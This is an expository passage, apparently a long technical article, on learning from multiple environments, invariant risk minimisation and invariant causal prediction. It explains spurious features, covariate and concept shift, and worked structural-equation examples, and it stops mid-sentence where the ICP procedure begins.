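# Learning from multiple environments and invariant risk minimisation: the causal approach to out-of-distribution generalisation

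## The problem of predicting under changed conditions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. In one approach, learning from multiple environments, researchers gather data under several conditions, keep the datasets separate, and look for relations to the target that stay the same across datasets. A predictor built on those relations should also work under conditions not yet observed. The approach comes from causal inference, the study of what happens to a system when someone changes part of it. Its best-known form in deep learning is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

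"Invariant Risk Minimization" opens with a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low error on these photographs but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target varies with the conditions.

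The example of the cow on the beach goes back to a real test. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. The researchers also measured the problem more rigorously, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger by moving past. A network trained at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at the new sites was still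 more than double, so the wider scene can't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera angle also differ from site to site.

Much larger models have the weakness too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. OpenAI's o3 got 85.48% of ordinary questions right, but only 50.00% when the image contained a misleading cue such as an umbrella on a sunny day (guessing would give 40.70%). The team built the test from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, so the gap measures how severe such failures are but gives little indication of how common they are. Drops in accuracy on unusual backgrounds can also have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the failures it examined in CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, to confusion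 between similar classes.

### Risk and the identical-distribution assumption

Let $f$ be a predictor that takes an input $X$ and returns a guess at a target $Y$, and let $\ell$ be a loss function that scores how wrong the guess is. Write $e$ for an environment, which for the moment just means one condition under which people measure inputs and target. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

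$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows the distribution of $(X^e, Y^e)$. What people have is a sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the training data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the $n$ pooled examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The justification for ERM assumes that every training example and every future example is drawn independently from the same distribution. The average loss of a fixed predictor then approaches its true risk as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers, and with suitable limits on the class of predictors this holds for all of them at once. Arjovsky (2019), in his thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, cites the classical result that no algorithm generalises better asymptotically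 than ERM in this setting if one assumes nothing about the distribution itself. His example of where the assumption holds is a translation system trained on some United Nations documents and tested on others. The assumption no longer holds if ordinary users send the system their own requests, with more colloquial phrasing and shorter sentences.

ERM minimises the average training loss, which approximates the risk under the training distribution. When conditions change, the risk that matters is the one under the new distribution, and a low training loss no longer ensures that this risk is low. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data does not reveal the problem, since the cows in it also stand on grass.

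More data of the same kind might fix this problem for cows. Arjovsky notes that a cow's shape goes with the label every time, while a green background goes with it perhaps 90% of the time, so with unlimited data and enough variety in the pictures, ERM would learn to prefer shape. In his account, the failure arises when networks have more parameters than data points. In other problems, including the one below, ERM fails even with infinite data.

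### Which part of the distribution changes

Any joint distribution of inputs and target splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

If only $P(X)$ changes between training and use, the change is called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat is the same. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the same input calls for a different prediction, and the change is usually called concept shift.

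Census data contain examples of both covariate shift, a change in $P(X)$, and concept shift, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of the fall to the change in $P(Y \mid X)$. They also created an artificial covariate shift within California by training mostly on young people and testing mostly on older people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the fall came from a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. A covariate shift can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a concept shift, but the remedies differ. The old data still contain the right rule under covariate shift, though with few examples in places, whereas concept shift makes the old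 rule wrong for the new population.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what $X$ includes. When Liu and colleagues added a census variable for English-speaking ability (ENG), the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, so much of the apparent change in $P(Y \mid X)$ had come from a missing input. Removing information can have the opposite effect, as the cow pictures show. If $X$ is the whole picture, a cow on a beach is labelled a cow in every country, and $P(Y \mid X)$ hardly changes. Liu and colleagues therefore expect concept shift to be weaker in image tasks, where people assign the labels by looking at the input. But $P(Y \mid X)$ does change with the proportion of cows on grass if $X$ is only the background colour, so a network that in effect uses only the background turns a covariate shift into a concept shift.

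Covariate shift and concept shift cannot always be separated. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the test inputs include regions with no training inputs. If the training distribution contains no cows on beaches, it does not determine $P(Y \mid X)$ for such an input, so the data cannot show whether that conditional changed. Specifying how conditions may differ therefore requires something beyond $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$.

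### A cause, a target and an effect

Causal inference supplies that with a structural equation model (SEM), a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Arjovsky's thesis has a small one with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \beta Y + N_2,$$

where the three noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The arrows matter. Each equation is an instruction for producing the variable on its left, and one runs them in order like lines of code. The causal parents of a variable are the variables that appear in its own equation, so $Y$ has the single parent $X_1$. The variable $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. One could picture $X_1$ as exposure to an infection, $Y$ as the amount of virus in the blood and $X_2$ as the reading of a laboratory test whose scale, $\beta$, differs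 between laboratories.

An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing $\beta = 10$ with $\beta = 20$ and fixing $X_2$ at zero are both interventions on $X_2$. Neither changes the equation for $Y$, so $Y$ depends on $X_1$ in the same way before and after, but the relationship between $Y$ and $X_2$ changes.

Now suppose the training data come half from $\beta = 10$ and half from $\beta = 20$, and the loss is squared error. The cause predicts $Y$ only up to the noise $N_Y$, so the predictor $f = X_1$ has risk 1. The effect predicts $Y$ much better. At $\beta = 10$, dividing $X_2$ by 10 gives $Y$ plus an error of variance 0.01. This is possible because the effect depends on all of $Y$, including the noise that the cause cannot predict, and if that dependence is strong enough, the effect is the better predictor. ERM with linear predictors therefore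 learns roughly $0.185\,X_1 + 0.054\,X_2$. Because $X_2$ takes much larger values than $X_1$, most of the prediction comes from the effect. These are population values, so more data from the same two settings would not change them.

| Value of $\beta$ | Risk of the cause alone, $f = X_1$ | Risk of the pooled ERM predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 1 | 0.29 |
| 20 (training) | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
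| −10 | 1 | 4.23 |
| −200 | 1 | 277 |

At $\beta = 0$ the effect carries no information about $Y$, and the ERM predictor does worse than one that uses only the cause. When $\beta$ is negative, a high value of the effect indicates a low $Y$, but the ERM predictor still raises its prediction. Its risk grows without limit as $\beta$ moves away from the training range.

### Low average risk and low worst-case risk

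The pooled predictor, which uses the effect, has lower risk than the predictor based on the cause when $\beta$ is between about 3.8 and 29.6, and higher risk outside that range. Somebody who is confident that future laboratories will use scales in that range should therefore use the pooled predictor. More generally, the choice depends on which environments matter and what one wants from the predictor across them.

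One aim is a low average risk. It needs a probability distribution $Q$ over environments, and asks for the $f$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}[R^e(f)]$. The other is a low worst-case risk, which Arjovsky and colleagues adopt:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the set of all environments, observed or hypothetical, in which the predictor should work. If that set includes every real value of $\beta$, a linear predictor can have a finite worst-case error only if it uses the cause alone, because any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the error grow without bound as $|\beta|$ increases.

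Average accuracy can hide poor performance under particular conditions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy on pictures of birds against matching and clashing backgrounds: 99.1% for landbirds on land, 90.5% for landbirds on water, 88.3% for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. The four figures average 87.0%, but a user whose pictures all show waterbirds on land should expect accuracy of about 70.1%. Arjovsky also objects to the average on practical grounds, because people rarely know enough about future conditions to write $Q$ down. He grants that ERM is essentially the best one can do if the training and test environments are independent draws from the same $Q$ and nothing else is known about them.

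A single very noisy environment can dominate the worst-case risk, so that two predictors score the same although one is clearly worse in every other environment. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) object that minimising the worst case makes predictors too cautious, because they guard against conditions that hardly ever occur. They propose instead to minimise the level that the risk stays below with a chosen high probability. They also note that minimising the worst case from a handful of training environments is impossible unless one restricts how environments may differ. In the three-variable example, the restriction is that the equation for $Y$ stays the same. Without some restriction of this kind, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ could contain an environment in which $Y$ is unrelated to both inputs, and no training data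 would help.

Minimising the worst risk across the training environments doesn't work here. The larger of the pooled predictor's two training risks is 0.29, against 1 for the predictor that uses only the cause, so this method will also put weight on the effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, minimising the worst training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks, and no choice of weights on $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ leads to the cause alone.

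### What shuffling discards

Yet the training data contain evidence of which relation is unstable, provided the environments are kept separate. When $Y$ is regressed on $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1 in both environments. When $Y$ is regressed on $X_2$ alone, it is about 0.100 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.050 at $\beta = 20$. The effect, $X_2$, is the stronger predictor in both environments, but its relation to the target changes between them, so that relation is likely to be unreliable in a third. Similarly, if 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass is strong, but the difference between the two figures shows that it is unstable.

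Standard practice removes that difference by mixing data from different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the identical-distribution assumption hold within the dataset, but it discards the information about what is stable across writers. Arjovsky and colleagues note that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". In the three-variable example, pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives one coefficient for each variable, 1 for the cause and 0.060 for the effect, and we can't tell from those two numbers that the second is unstable.

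## What an environment is, and how it differs from a domain

In the three-variable example, comparing the two training datasets exposed the unstable relation only because the equation for $Y$ was the same in both. Researchers in causal inference include this requirement in their definition of an environment. Most machine-learning research on domains does not require it and relies on a different assumption to relate the datasets.

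### Interventions that leave the target's equation alone

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical method that tests which sets of variables predict the target in the same way in every environment. They start from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of experimental conditions. For each condition $e$ the researcher has a sample of inputs $X^e = (X_1^e, \dots, X_p^e)$ and target $Y^e$. The assumption is that some subset $S^*$ of the inputs satisfies, for every $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$,

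$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e), \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*}.$$

The function $g$ and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ have no superscript $e$ because they are the same in every environment. The symbol $\perp$ means that the noise is independent of the inputs in $S^*$. The distribution of $Y$ given $X_{S^*}$ is therefore the same in every environment, while the inputs may have any distribution.

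A short proof shows that in a linear SEM without loops or hidden common causes, the causal parents of $Y$ satisfy the assumption as long as the environments arise from interventions on variables other than $Y$. These interventions don't change the equation for $Y$, so it has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. The interventions can even fix a variable at a value or change the causal links among the other variables.

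Environments can differ through interventions that the researcher doesn't know about. Peters and colleagues list plain observation, a known intervention on a known variable, a random intervention at an unknown place, and observation in changed surroundings as possible environments. One of their examples uses gene-knockout experiments to study the activity of a gene called YMR321C. The first environment consists of undisturbed measurements, and the second of measurements taken after other genes were knocked out. YMR321C's activity varies more in the knockout data, so its distribution alone is not invariant. After conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution no longer differs significantly between the two environments. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity, though a set of variables can pass such a test without containing the causes.

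Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly looser definition for IRM. They take an SEM over the inputs and $Y$, write $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ for the causal parents of $Y$, and count an intervention $e$ as valid if it meets three conditions:

1. The causal graph stays acyclic, so no variable becomes its own indirect cause.
2. $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$, so the average target for given values of the causes does not change.
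3. $\mathbb{V}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$, the variance of the target around that average, stays within a finite range.

The condition on the mean matters most, because under squared error the conditional mean is the best prediction from the causes. The noise level around that mean may change between environments, which ICP does not allow. Arjovsky and colleagues allow it because noise levels vary in real problems without changing the best prediction rule. They limit the variance because the worst-case risk would be infinite for every predictor if the noise could grow without bound. Subtracting an environment-specific baseline from each risk would make this limit unnecessary.

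In the three-variable model, where $Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 \leftarrow \beta Y + N_2$, the two definitions differ only on the noise.

| Change to the model | Valid for Peters and colleagues? | Valid for Arjovsky and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \leftarrow 5N_1$ | Yes | Yes |
| $X_2 \leftarrow 10^6$ | Yes | Yes |
| $Y \leftarrow X_1 + 3N_Y$ | No, the noise distribution changes | Yes, if the permitted range includes a variance of 9 |
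| $Y \leftarrow X_1 + 2 + N_Y$ | No | No, the mean shifts by 2 |
| $X_1 \leftarrow X_2$ | No, a loop passes through $Y$ | No, the graph has a cycle |

The set of all environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, consists of every distribution of $(X, Y)$ that a valid intervention on the SEM can produce. The training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, are a small subset of it. Most environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ will never occur. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues include environments "where we switch off the Sun".

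### A domain as a draw from a distribution over distributions

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of inputs and targets. The definition does not refer to a causal graph or to interventions.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), which extends a 2011 conference paper, takes its motivating problem from flow cytometry. This technique measures physical and chemical attributes of single cells, for instance in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells, which clinics do by drawing boundaries by hand on a series of scatter plots. A laboratory has many past patients whose cells an expert has labelled. Each patient is a domain,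 the cell distributions differ between patients for biological and technical reasons, and the aim is a classifier that works on the next patient.

Something must connect the next patient to the earlier ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume a probability distribution $\mu$ whose draws are themselves joint distributions. Sampling then has two stages: a domain $P$ comes from $\mu$, and the examples come from $P$. The new domain is one more independent draw from the same $\mu$. With unlimited unlabelled data from the new domain, the risk to minimise is

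$$R^{\mu}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P}\left[\ell(f(P_X, X), Y)\right].$$

This is the average risk over environments, weighted by $\mu$. It reintroduces the identical-distribution assumption, but for whole domains instead of single examples. Later work kept the two-stage scheme. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019) adds the assumption that the distribution over domains has finite variance and a single peak, and *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) calls the distribution over domains a "mother" distribution.

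The predictor in the formula takes an extra argument, $P_X$, the distribution of inputs in the domain at hand. Blanchard and colleagues let both $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ differ between domains, and the predictor can use $P_X$ to adjust. They prove that if $P(X)$ determines $P(Y \mid X)$, the best $f$ attains the lowest possible risk in almost every domain without any labels from that domain. Muandet and colleagues make a related assumption, that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable or varies smoothly with $P(X)$.

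The three-variable example meets this condition when only $\beta$ varies. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ equals $\beta$, so a batch of unlabelled measurements from a new laboratory reveals its scale, sign included. The best predictor is then

$$f(P_X, X) = \frac{X_1 + \beta X_2}{1 + \beta^2},$$

with risk $1/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta = -10$ that is about 0.01, against 1 for the cause alone and 4.23 for the pooled ERM predictor. The unstable relation turns out to be extremely useful to anyone who can tell which version of it applies. Learning the formula from data is another matter. Two laboratories with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ give no evidence about negative scales, and the guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove needs the number of domains to go to infinity. Arjovsky, by contrast, is interested in strong guarantees from a small number of training distributions.

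### What data each setting allows

Several research problems involve more than one dataset. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what data is available in training and where the model is tested. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies the main ones this way. The table adapts that scheme and adds rows for the causal setting and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

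| Setting | Data in training | Where testing takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-domain or multitask learning | Labelled data from several domains | New examples from the same domains |
| Multi-source domain adaptation | Labelled data from several domains, plus unlabelled inputs from the test domain | The test domain |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several domains | A new domain |
| Learning from multiple environments | Labelled data from several environments | Any environment that a valid intervention can produce |
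| Reinforcement learning | Experience of acting in one or more simulated or real worlds | New tasks in the same world, or other worlds |

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a domain adaptation method can measure how unlabelled inputs from the new domain differ from the training inputs. Without those unlabelled inputs, a method has to infer from the training domains alone what is likely to stay stable. However, adaptation has to be repeated for each new domain, which Muandet and colleagues regard as a serious drawback in medicine, where every patient would need a retrained classifier. If even a few labels from the new domain are available, the problem is usually called transfer learning. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) makes the same three-way distinction between labelled, unlabelled and no access to data from the new domain. The method of Blanchard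 and colleagues falls between the categories because it uses no test data in training but needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it can make a prediction.

In reinforcement learning, "environment" has an older meaning: the world in which the agent acts. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents, treats each text-based world as an environment with its own set of tasks. It calls testing on unseen tasks in the same world "in-domain" and testing in other worlds, which may have different states, actions and dynamics, "cross-domain". Two such worlds need not share any equation, so the causal approach does not guarantee that a system trained in one will work in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless suggest treating separate reinforcement learning episodes as environments in their sense, to find the part of a behaviour that leads to reward in all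 of them.

### The same files under two descriptions

Domain generalisation and learning from multiple environments have nearly identical rows in the table, and the training data can be the same files. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat them as the same problem, writing that the causality literature calls domain generalisation "learning from multiple environments". Their benchmark suite, DomainBed, contains a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made for IRM and several from the domain literature. The files don't show which description applies, because the two differ in what the researcher assumes about data that nobody has collected yet.

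The datasets belong together under the domain description because they all came from $\mu$, and under the causal description because the same equation produced the target in each. Neither assumption implies the other. Datasets drawn from $\mu$ can each have a different rule for $Y$, and an experimenter who sets $\beta$ to 10 and then to 20 has two valid environments that were not drawn at random.

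The assumptions also differ in which laboratories count as a fair test. Suppose the scales of real laboratories cluster around 15, with a standard deviation of 3. A laboratory with $\beta = -200$ then has almost no weight under $\mu$, so a method that does badly there has not failed at its task. But the laboratory still belongs to $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and a predictor that uses the effect fails on it. A laboratory where $Y$ responds twice as strongly to $X_1$ can be an ordinary draw from $\mu$, but no valid intervention produces it, so the causal approach gives no guarantee for it.

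The usual aim also differs, since work on domains minimises average risk and work on environments minimises worst-case risk, although authors do not keep to this division. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines domain generalisation as learning a predictor that works across all possible environments. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) use the term "environment" throughout but minimise an average over environments drawn from a distribution $p(e)$. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report mean accuracy over held-out domains, even for methods designed for the worst case.

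A paper's choice between the words "environment" and "domain" doesn't reliably show which concept it means. Blanchard and colleagues call a distribution a "task" and note in a footnote that "domain" and "environment" are also common. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses the phrase "environments or domains", *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) describes domain generalisation methods as using "environment labels", and *From Approximation to Emergence* uses "source environments" and "target domain" in the same sentence. Arjovsky's thesis introduces environments only as the indices of a family of distributions and adds the causal restrictions later.

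The loose usage sometimes hides a violation of the causal definition. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025) describes neural networks that simulate collapsing piles of grains, and defines each environment as a joint distribution of inputs and outputs. A network trained on a material with an internal friction angle of 30° makes errors at 20° and 40°. The target is the grains' motion, which depends partly on friction. If the friction angle is not among the inputs, changing it changes the target's equation, so the three materials are different domains but not environments of one SEM. If the angle is an input, changing it is a valid intervention on one of the target's causes.

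### Testing the causal definition on real data

Hospitals are a standard example of environments, but whether they meet the causal definition depends on how the labels were assigned. Slavutsky and Blei consider predicting pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays. If the hospitals differ only in their imaging protocols and their patients' illnesses, the diagnosis depends on the underlying pathology in the same way everywhere, and the definition is met. If doctors at different hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the hospital affects the label directly. Two patients with the same pathology can then receive different labels, and in general no representation of the image can make the label independent of the hospital. Slavutsky and Blei give each environment its own random shift in the prediction score, estimate how much the shifts vary, and average over them when predicting for a new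 hospital. This method gives up invariance and assumes that new hospitals resemble draws from the same population as the old ones.

A more objective label doesn't necessarily help. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-rays labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. The label no longer depends on a doctor's reading of the image, but the problem is now anti-causal, because the disease (the target) causes the image (the input). If none of the causes of the disease are measured, $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ is empty and the condition on the mean reduces to $\mathbb{E}[Y^e] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. Two hospitals with different rates of cancer violate it. Recording the causes that account for the difference, perhaps age and smoking, would restore the condition on the mean.

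The domains of Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned by angles from 0° to 75° with one domain for each angle, qualify more easily as environments. People disagree about the direction of causation in digit recognition. One view, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to Schölkopf, is that the digit in the writer's mind causes the pixels. Another is that a person looks at the pixels and produces the label. Rotation is a valid intervention on both views, because it changes how the image looks without changing whatever determines the digit. DomainBed also divides the digits evenly among the angles, so the proportions of the digits should be about the same in each. The argument depends on the range of angles, because at 180° a 6 looks like a 9, and an annotator who saw only the turned image would label it differently.

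Photographs and cartoons fit the definition less well. PACS, another dataset in DomainBed, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. It is doubtful that one set of equations with one change describes both photographs and cartoons, even though one can write an SEM in which each domain sets a "style" variable to a different value. A photograph records an animal that was in front of a camera, whereas a cartoonist decides to draw a dog and then produces the picture. If the target is what a person would call the picture, the mean condition is still plausible, since people use much the same names for both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly judge that the domain in such datasets probably carries no information about the true mapping from image to label. The change from photographs to cartoons is then a covariate shift to inputs outside those covered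 in training. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on such inputs.

The distribution-over-domains view isn't obviously better suited to PACS. It would treat photograph, painting, cartoon and sketch as four independent draws from a population of styles. Such a population may not exist, and if it does, we can learn little about it from four draws. The assumption is much more natural for patients in a clinic, who arrive in large numbers from a real population.

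Regions with different labelling conventions are not valid environments under the causal definition. Arjovsky's version of the cow example compares pictures from the United Kingdom, where cows mostly stand on grass, with pictures from Goa, where more of them stand on beaches. These are valid environments if annotators in both places mean the same thing by "cow". If annotators in one region also label water buffalo as cows, the same picture of a buffalo gets different labels in the two regions. The relation between shape and label then varies, as does the relation between background and label, and a method that discards every varying relation would discard some of the shape information needed to recognise cows. Arjovsky and colleagues state that predicting annotations has a stable answer only if the annotation process is shared across environments. One remedy is to add the labelling convention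 as an input. It then becomes a cause of the label, and a single equation covers both regions, but a user in a third region would have to know which convention applies there.

### Dividing one dataset into environments

Splitting a single large dataset at random does no harm, but it doesn't create useful environments, because both parts follow the same distribution. Every relation then looks stable, including the spurious ones. Peters and colleagues show that with jointly Gaussian data and identical environments, every subset of the inputs passes the invariance test, so the test can't identify any causes.

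Imperfect grouping does similar but milder damage. An observed environment may mix several underlying conditions, as when one hospital's records combine images from two scanners. If none of those conditions changes the target's equation, the mixture doesn't either. Merging environments therefore keeps the target's relationship to its causes invariant but makes it harder to rule out other variables as causes. Peters and colleagues describe merging as a trade-off, because larger groups also give the tests more statistical power.

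Splitting on a measured variable can create real differences, and the choice of variable decides whether the result is valid. Let $U$ be a variable other than $Y$ that is not a descendant of $Y$, meaning that no chain of causal arrows leads from $Y$ to $U$. One way to be sure of this is to choose something that happened before $Y$. Peters and colleagues show that for any function $h$ of $U$,

$$Y \mid X_{S^*} \;\overset{d}{=}\; Y \mid X_{S^*},\, h(U) = z,$$

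where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as" and $S^*$ is the set of causal parents. Once the causes are known, learning the value of $h(U)$ adds nothing about $Y$, so the groups are valid environments. They expect the split to be more informative when $U$ is not itself one of the causes. How many of the causes such a split can identify remained an open question in their paper.

A split on an effect of the target is a different matter. Take the three-variable model with $\beta = 10$ and put the examples with positive $X_2$ in one group and the rest in another. In the undivided data, the regression of $Y$ on the cause is simply $X_1$. Within the groups it becomes

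$$0.54\,X_1 + 0.82 \quad (X_2 > 0), \qquad 0.54\,X_1 - 0.82 \quad (X_2 \le 0).$$

The positive group contains mostly examples in which $Y$ is high, in some cases because of the noise $N_Y$. Selection therefore makes the noise depend on the cause within each group, and shifts the average noise in opposite directions in the two groups. The regression of $Y$ on the effect is about $0.100\,X_2$ in both groups, because selecting on a variable does not change the distribution of $Y$ given that variable. A method that looks for invariant relations would reject the cause and keep the effect. Methods that infer missing environment labels from the data run the same risk if the groups they find depend on an effect of the target.

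Such splits can also arise by accident. If a local clinic sends every patient with a high test reading to a specialist hospital, the two institutions' records look like two environments, but the test reading, which is an effect of the disease, determined where each patient went.

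## Invariant prediction and its link to causes

In the examples so far, we knew which variable caused the target. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is for cases where the causes are unknown. Peters and colleagues argue that the causes of a target give invariant predictions, and they use this property to search for the causes in data from several environments.

### From causes to invariance

The argument has three premises:

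1. Mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that a change to one variable's equation leaves the other variables' equations as they were.
2. The environments differ only through changes to the equations of variables other than $Y$.
3. The researcher has measured all the causal parents of $Y$, and the remaining noise in its equation is independent of them.

It follows that the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is the same in every environment.

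The idea of autonomy, later also called modularity or stability, goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. In the infection example, it means that recalibrating the laboratory test changes the readings but not the process by which exposure puts virus in the blood. SEMs have autonomy built in, but real systems may lack it. If doctors respond to higher readings on the new scale by treating patients earlier, the recalibration also changes how much virus a given exposure leads to.

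Researchers can sometimes check that the environments do not change the target's equation. In the gene-knockout experiments, they know which gene each strain lacks, so they can exclude the strain that lacks the target gene. When researchers don't know which environments intervene on the target, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that at most $V$ do. A set of variables then passes if its relation to $Y$ is invariant across some group of all but $V$ environments.

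It is usually harder to know whether the data include every parent. An unmeasured parent does no harm if its distribution is the same in every environment and it is unrelated to the measured parents, because it then acts as extra noise. It causes problems if it also affects a measured parent. Suppose that $A$ causes $B$, $B$ causes $Y$, and an unmeasured variable $H$ raises both $B$ and $Y$. Among cases with the same $B$, those with a high $A$ tend to have a low $H$ and therefore a low $Y$. The relation between $B$ and $Y$ depends on the distribution of $A$, so an intervention on $A$ changes that relation, even though $B$ is the only measured parent. The sets $\{A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are still invariant, and a search for invariant sets will pick out $A$, an indirect cause. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no exact cancellations between effects, hidden variables can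 lead ICP to select indirect causes but not effects of the target.

### Why invariance does not identify the causes

A set of variables can have an invariant relation to $Y$ without being the set of its parents, so the converse of the argument is false. The three-variable example with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ shows this. Only the equation for the effect $X_2$ changes between the two environments, so $Y$ has variance 2 in both. Always predicting the mean of $Y$, whatever the inputs, therefore gives errors with the same distribution in both environments. This makes the empty set invariant, and $\{X_1\}$ is invariant too.

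Several non-empty sets can also be invariant. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example with four inputs. $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause $Y$, $X_2$ causes $X_3$, and $X_4$ is an effect of $Y$. The first environment has no intervention, the second has one on $X_1$, and the third has one on $X_2$. The invariant sets are the six that contain $X_1$ and at least one of $X_2$ and $X_3$, with or without $X_4$.

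The set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is invariant because $X_2$ can stand in for $X_3$ as long as nothing changes the way $X_2$ produces $X_3$. Three of the sets include the effect $X_4$, because no environment changes how $Y$ produces it. An intervention on $X_3$ or $X_4$ would rule out some of these sets, so part of the problem is that the environments don't vary enough.

Even interventions on every cause can fail to reveal the causes if effects cancel. Peters and colleagues give the example $Y = A + B + \varepsilon_Y$ with $B = -A + \varepsilon_B$, where $A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ have the same distribution. Without interventions, the direct effect of $A$ on $Y$ cancels its effect through $B$, which leaves $Y = \varepsilon_B + \varepsilon_Y$. Fixing $A$ at zero gives the same expression, and fixing $B$ at zero gives $Y = A + \varepsilon_Y$, which has the same distribution. $Y$ therefore has the same distribution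 in all three environments, so the empty set is invariant. Such a cancellation requires exact coefficients and an intervention at exactly the variable's usual mean, so it should be rare.

### The ICP procedure

ICP deals with the surplus of invariant sets by keeping only the variables that all of them share. In the linear case, the procedure is as follows:

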